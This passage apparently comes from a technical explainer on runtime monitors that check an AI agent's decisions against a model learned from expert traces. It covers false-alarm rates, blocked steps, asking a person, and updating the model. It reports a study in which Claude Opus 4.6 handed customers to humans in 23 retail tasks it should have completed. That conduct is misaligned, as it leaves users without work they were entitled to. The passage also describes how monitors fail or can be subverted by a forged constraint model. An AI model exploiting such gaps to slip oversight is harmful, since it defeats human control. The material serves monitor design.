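A runtime check makes a judgement at every decision, so even a low rate of false alarms can affect many runs. Let $p$ be the chance that the check flags a correct decision and $n$ the number of decisions in a run. If the errors are independent, the chance that a completely correct run gets at least one flag is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a rate of 0.5% and 200 decisions, about the length of the longest traces in Wallace's second test domain, this is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. Shorter runs and lower rates give the following results:

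| False alarms per decision | 20 decisions | 50 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.025% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

To flag no more than 5% of correct 200-decision runs, the check can raise at most about one false alarm per 3,900 decisions.

Most flags will be false if real errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs of 200 decisions each, and 20 of the runs contain an error, which the check always finds. If the check also wrongly flags 0.5% of correct decisions, it will flag about 620 of the 980 correct runs, and only about 3% of the flagged runs will contain an error. Li and colleagues' monitor did much better when they applied it to 216 runs with publicly available skills. It flagged 44 runs, and they confirmed a violation in 34 of those.

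False alarms from a learned model are unlikely to be independent, because they usually come from something the expert traces didn't include. If the expert never flew in strong wind, the check may flag the same harmless correction throughout every windy flight and raise no false alarms on calm days. Suppose the check wrongly flags 0.5% of decisions and each flight has 200 decisions, which gives an average of one false alarm per flight. That average could come from 20 false alarms in each of the 5% of flights with strong wind, or from exactly one in every flight, so the share of correct flights with a flag could be 5% or 100%.

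An engineer should measure false alarms as the share of correct runs that are flagged, as Huang and colleagues did when they set PrefixGuard's alarm threshold. If the finished check flags none of 59 held-out expert runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than about 5% of the expert's runs in similar conditions. This bound doesn't apply to conditions that the expert never recorded, or to an agent that does the task correctly in a way the expert never used.

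### Blocking the step

In S-Assess, a false alarm doesn't necessarily stop the agent, because the agent moves on to the next operator in its ranking. For example, if the check wrongly rejects computing the heading first, the agent may set its altitude instead, which does little harm.

The agent's second choice may also be much worse. Suppose its aircraft is short of fuel and it proposes to divert to the nearest airfield, which the expert never had to do. The model has no node for diverting, so the check rejects the proposal. If the agent's next choice is to continue to the waypoint, the check accepts it, and the aircraft flies on with too little fuel. S-Assess raises no exception because an acceptable operator remained. An engineer could at least have the library log every rejected first choice so that someone can find these cases later.

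When no operator remains, Wallace suggests that the agent could do nothing, use a more general set of rules to find other options, or hand the decision to a person. Doing nothing is reasonable for an agent that handles customer requests, but not for one flying an aircraft, because the aircraft keeps moving. The more general rules could include a safe default, such as circling at the present altitude, and the constraint model would have to permit it under every goal.

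An agent that blocks itself too often may also achieve nothing. SOTERIA therefore gives the agent the reason for each block and a simplified version of its plan that shows the remaining steps. Li and colleagues suggest returning the agent's workspace to its last saved state and letting the agent plan again. This can restore files in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system) but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

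### Asking a person

Whether to ask a person about a flagged step depends on how likely the step is to be wrong and on the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose a flagged step has a 3% chance of being wrong, allowing a wrong step loses 1,000 units, and blocking a correct one loses 5. The average loss is $0.03 \times 1000 = 30$ units from allowing flagged steps and $0.97 \times 5 = 4.85$ units from blocking them. If the person always answers correctly, asking is best when the loss from asking is less than 4.85 units.

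Asking a person to approve a decision delays it. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres while someone takes 30 seconds to answer. After many false alarms, the person may also start approving requests without reading them.

Giving an agent an easy way to hand over its work can also lead it to hand over tasks it should complete. He and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, running without a guardrail, passed the customer to a human in 23 of the retail tasks in which it should have made a change itself. In one, it identified the customer, found the order and looked up the product, then handed over instead of making the exchange.

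People can judge a flag more quickly if it comes with a reason. A check based on Wallace's tree can give one, such as "the agent did set-heading before compute-heading, but the expert always did compute-heading first". In a 2007 talk, Wallace cited research in which people trusted software more when it explained why it might make mistakes or could justify its actions. Trust is helpful here only if the explanation also lets people recognise when the check is wrong.

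*Towards a Generic Infrastructure to Adjust the Autonomy of Soar Agents* (Wallace and Henry, 2008) addresses how much a Soar agent should decide for itself. *ECS* (Henry, 2011) extends the self-assessment framework so that a user can monitor and regulate the agent's reasoning, for situations where the agent's knowledge may be inadequate or unsafe.

### Updating the model after a false alarm

If an expert confirms that a flagged step was correct, the engineer can treat the run as another expert trace and give it to Create-Hierarchy. For example, a model learned from two flights might reject a turn because the agent hasn't computed a heading, and the pilot might explain that the heading was already known. The program then changes compute-heading to a Sometimes node, which prevents the same false alarm from happening again.

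Learning from the rest of the run should do little harm to the model, even though nobody has examined it, because the check accepted all the other steps and so they broke no constraint that it enforces. But if the check ignores parameters, the program would widen their permitted ranges to include whatever values the agent used.

The program can remove each constraint only once, so the early weeks of use should produce the most false alarms. It would be sensible to have an expert available then.

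The tree can't store the situation in which the pilot approved the turn, so the corrected model also accepts an agent that skips compute-heading when the heading isn't known. A mistaken approval also does the same damage to the model as an expert's mistake during a flight. An engineer can reduce this risk by letting the pilot approve a single step without changing the model, and by changing the model only after someone has reviewed the case without time pressure.

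Approvals of this kind only ever loosen the model, so they can't help when the check has missed an error.

To handle changing rules, Wallace suggests building an agent that can do its task in many ways and having S-Assess enforce whichever rules currently apply. When the law changes, the agent would obtain a new constraint model from its environment and need no other change. Someone would have to make sure the new model came from a legitimate source, because anyone who could supply a false one would control what the agent may do.
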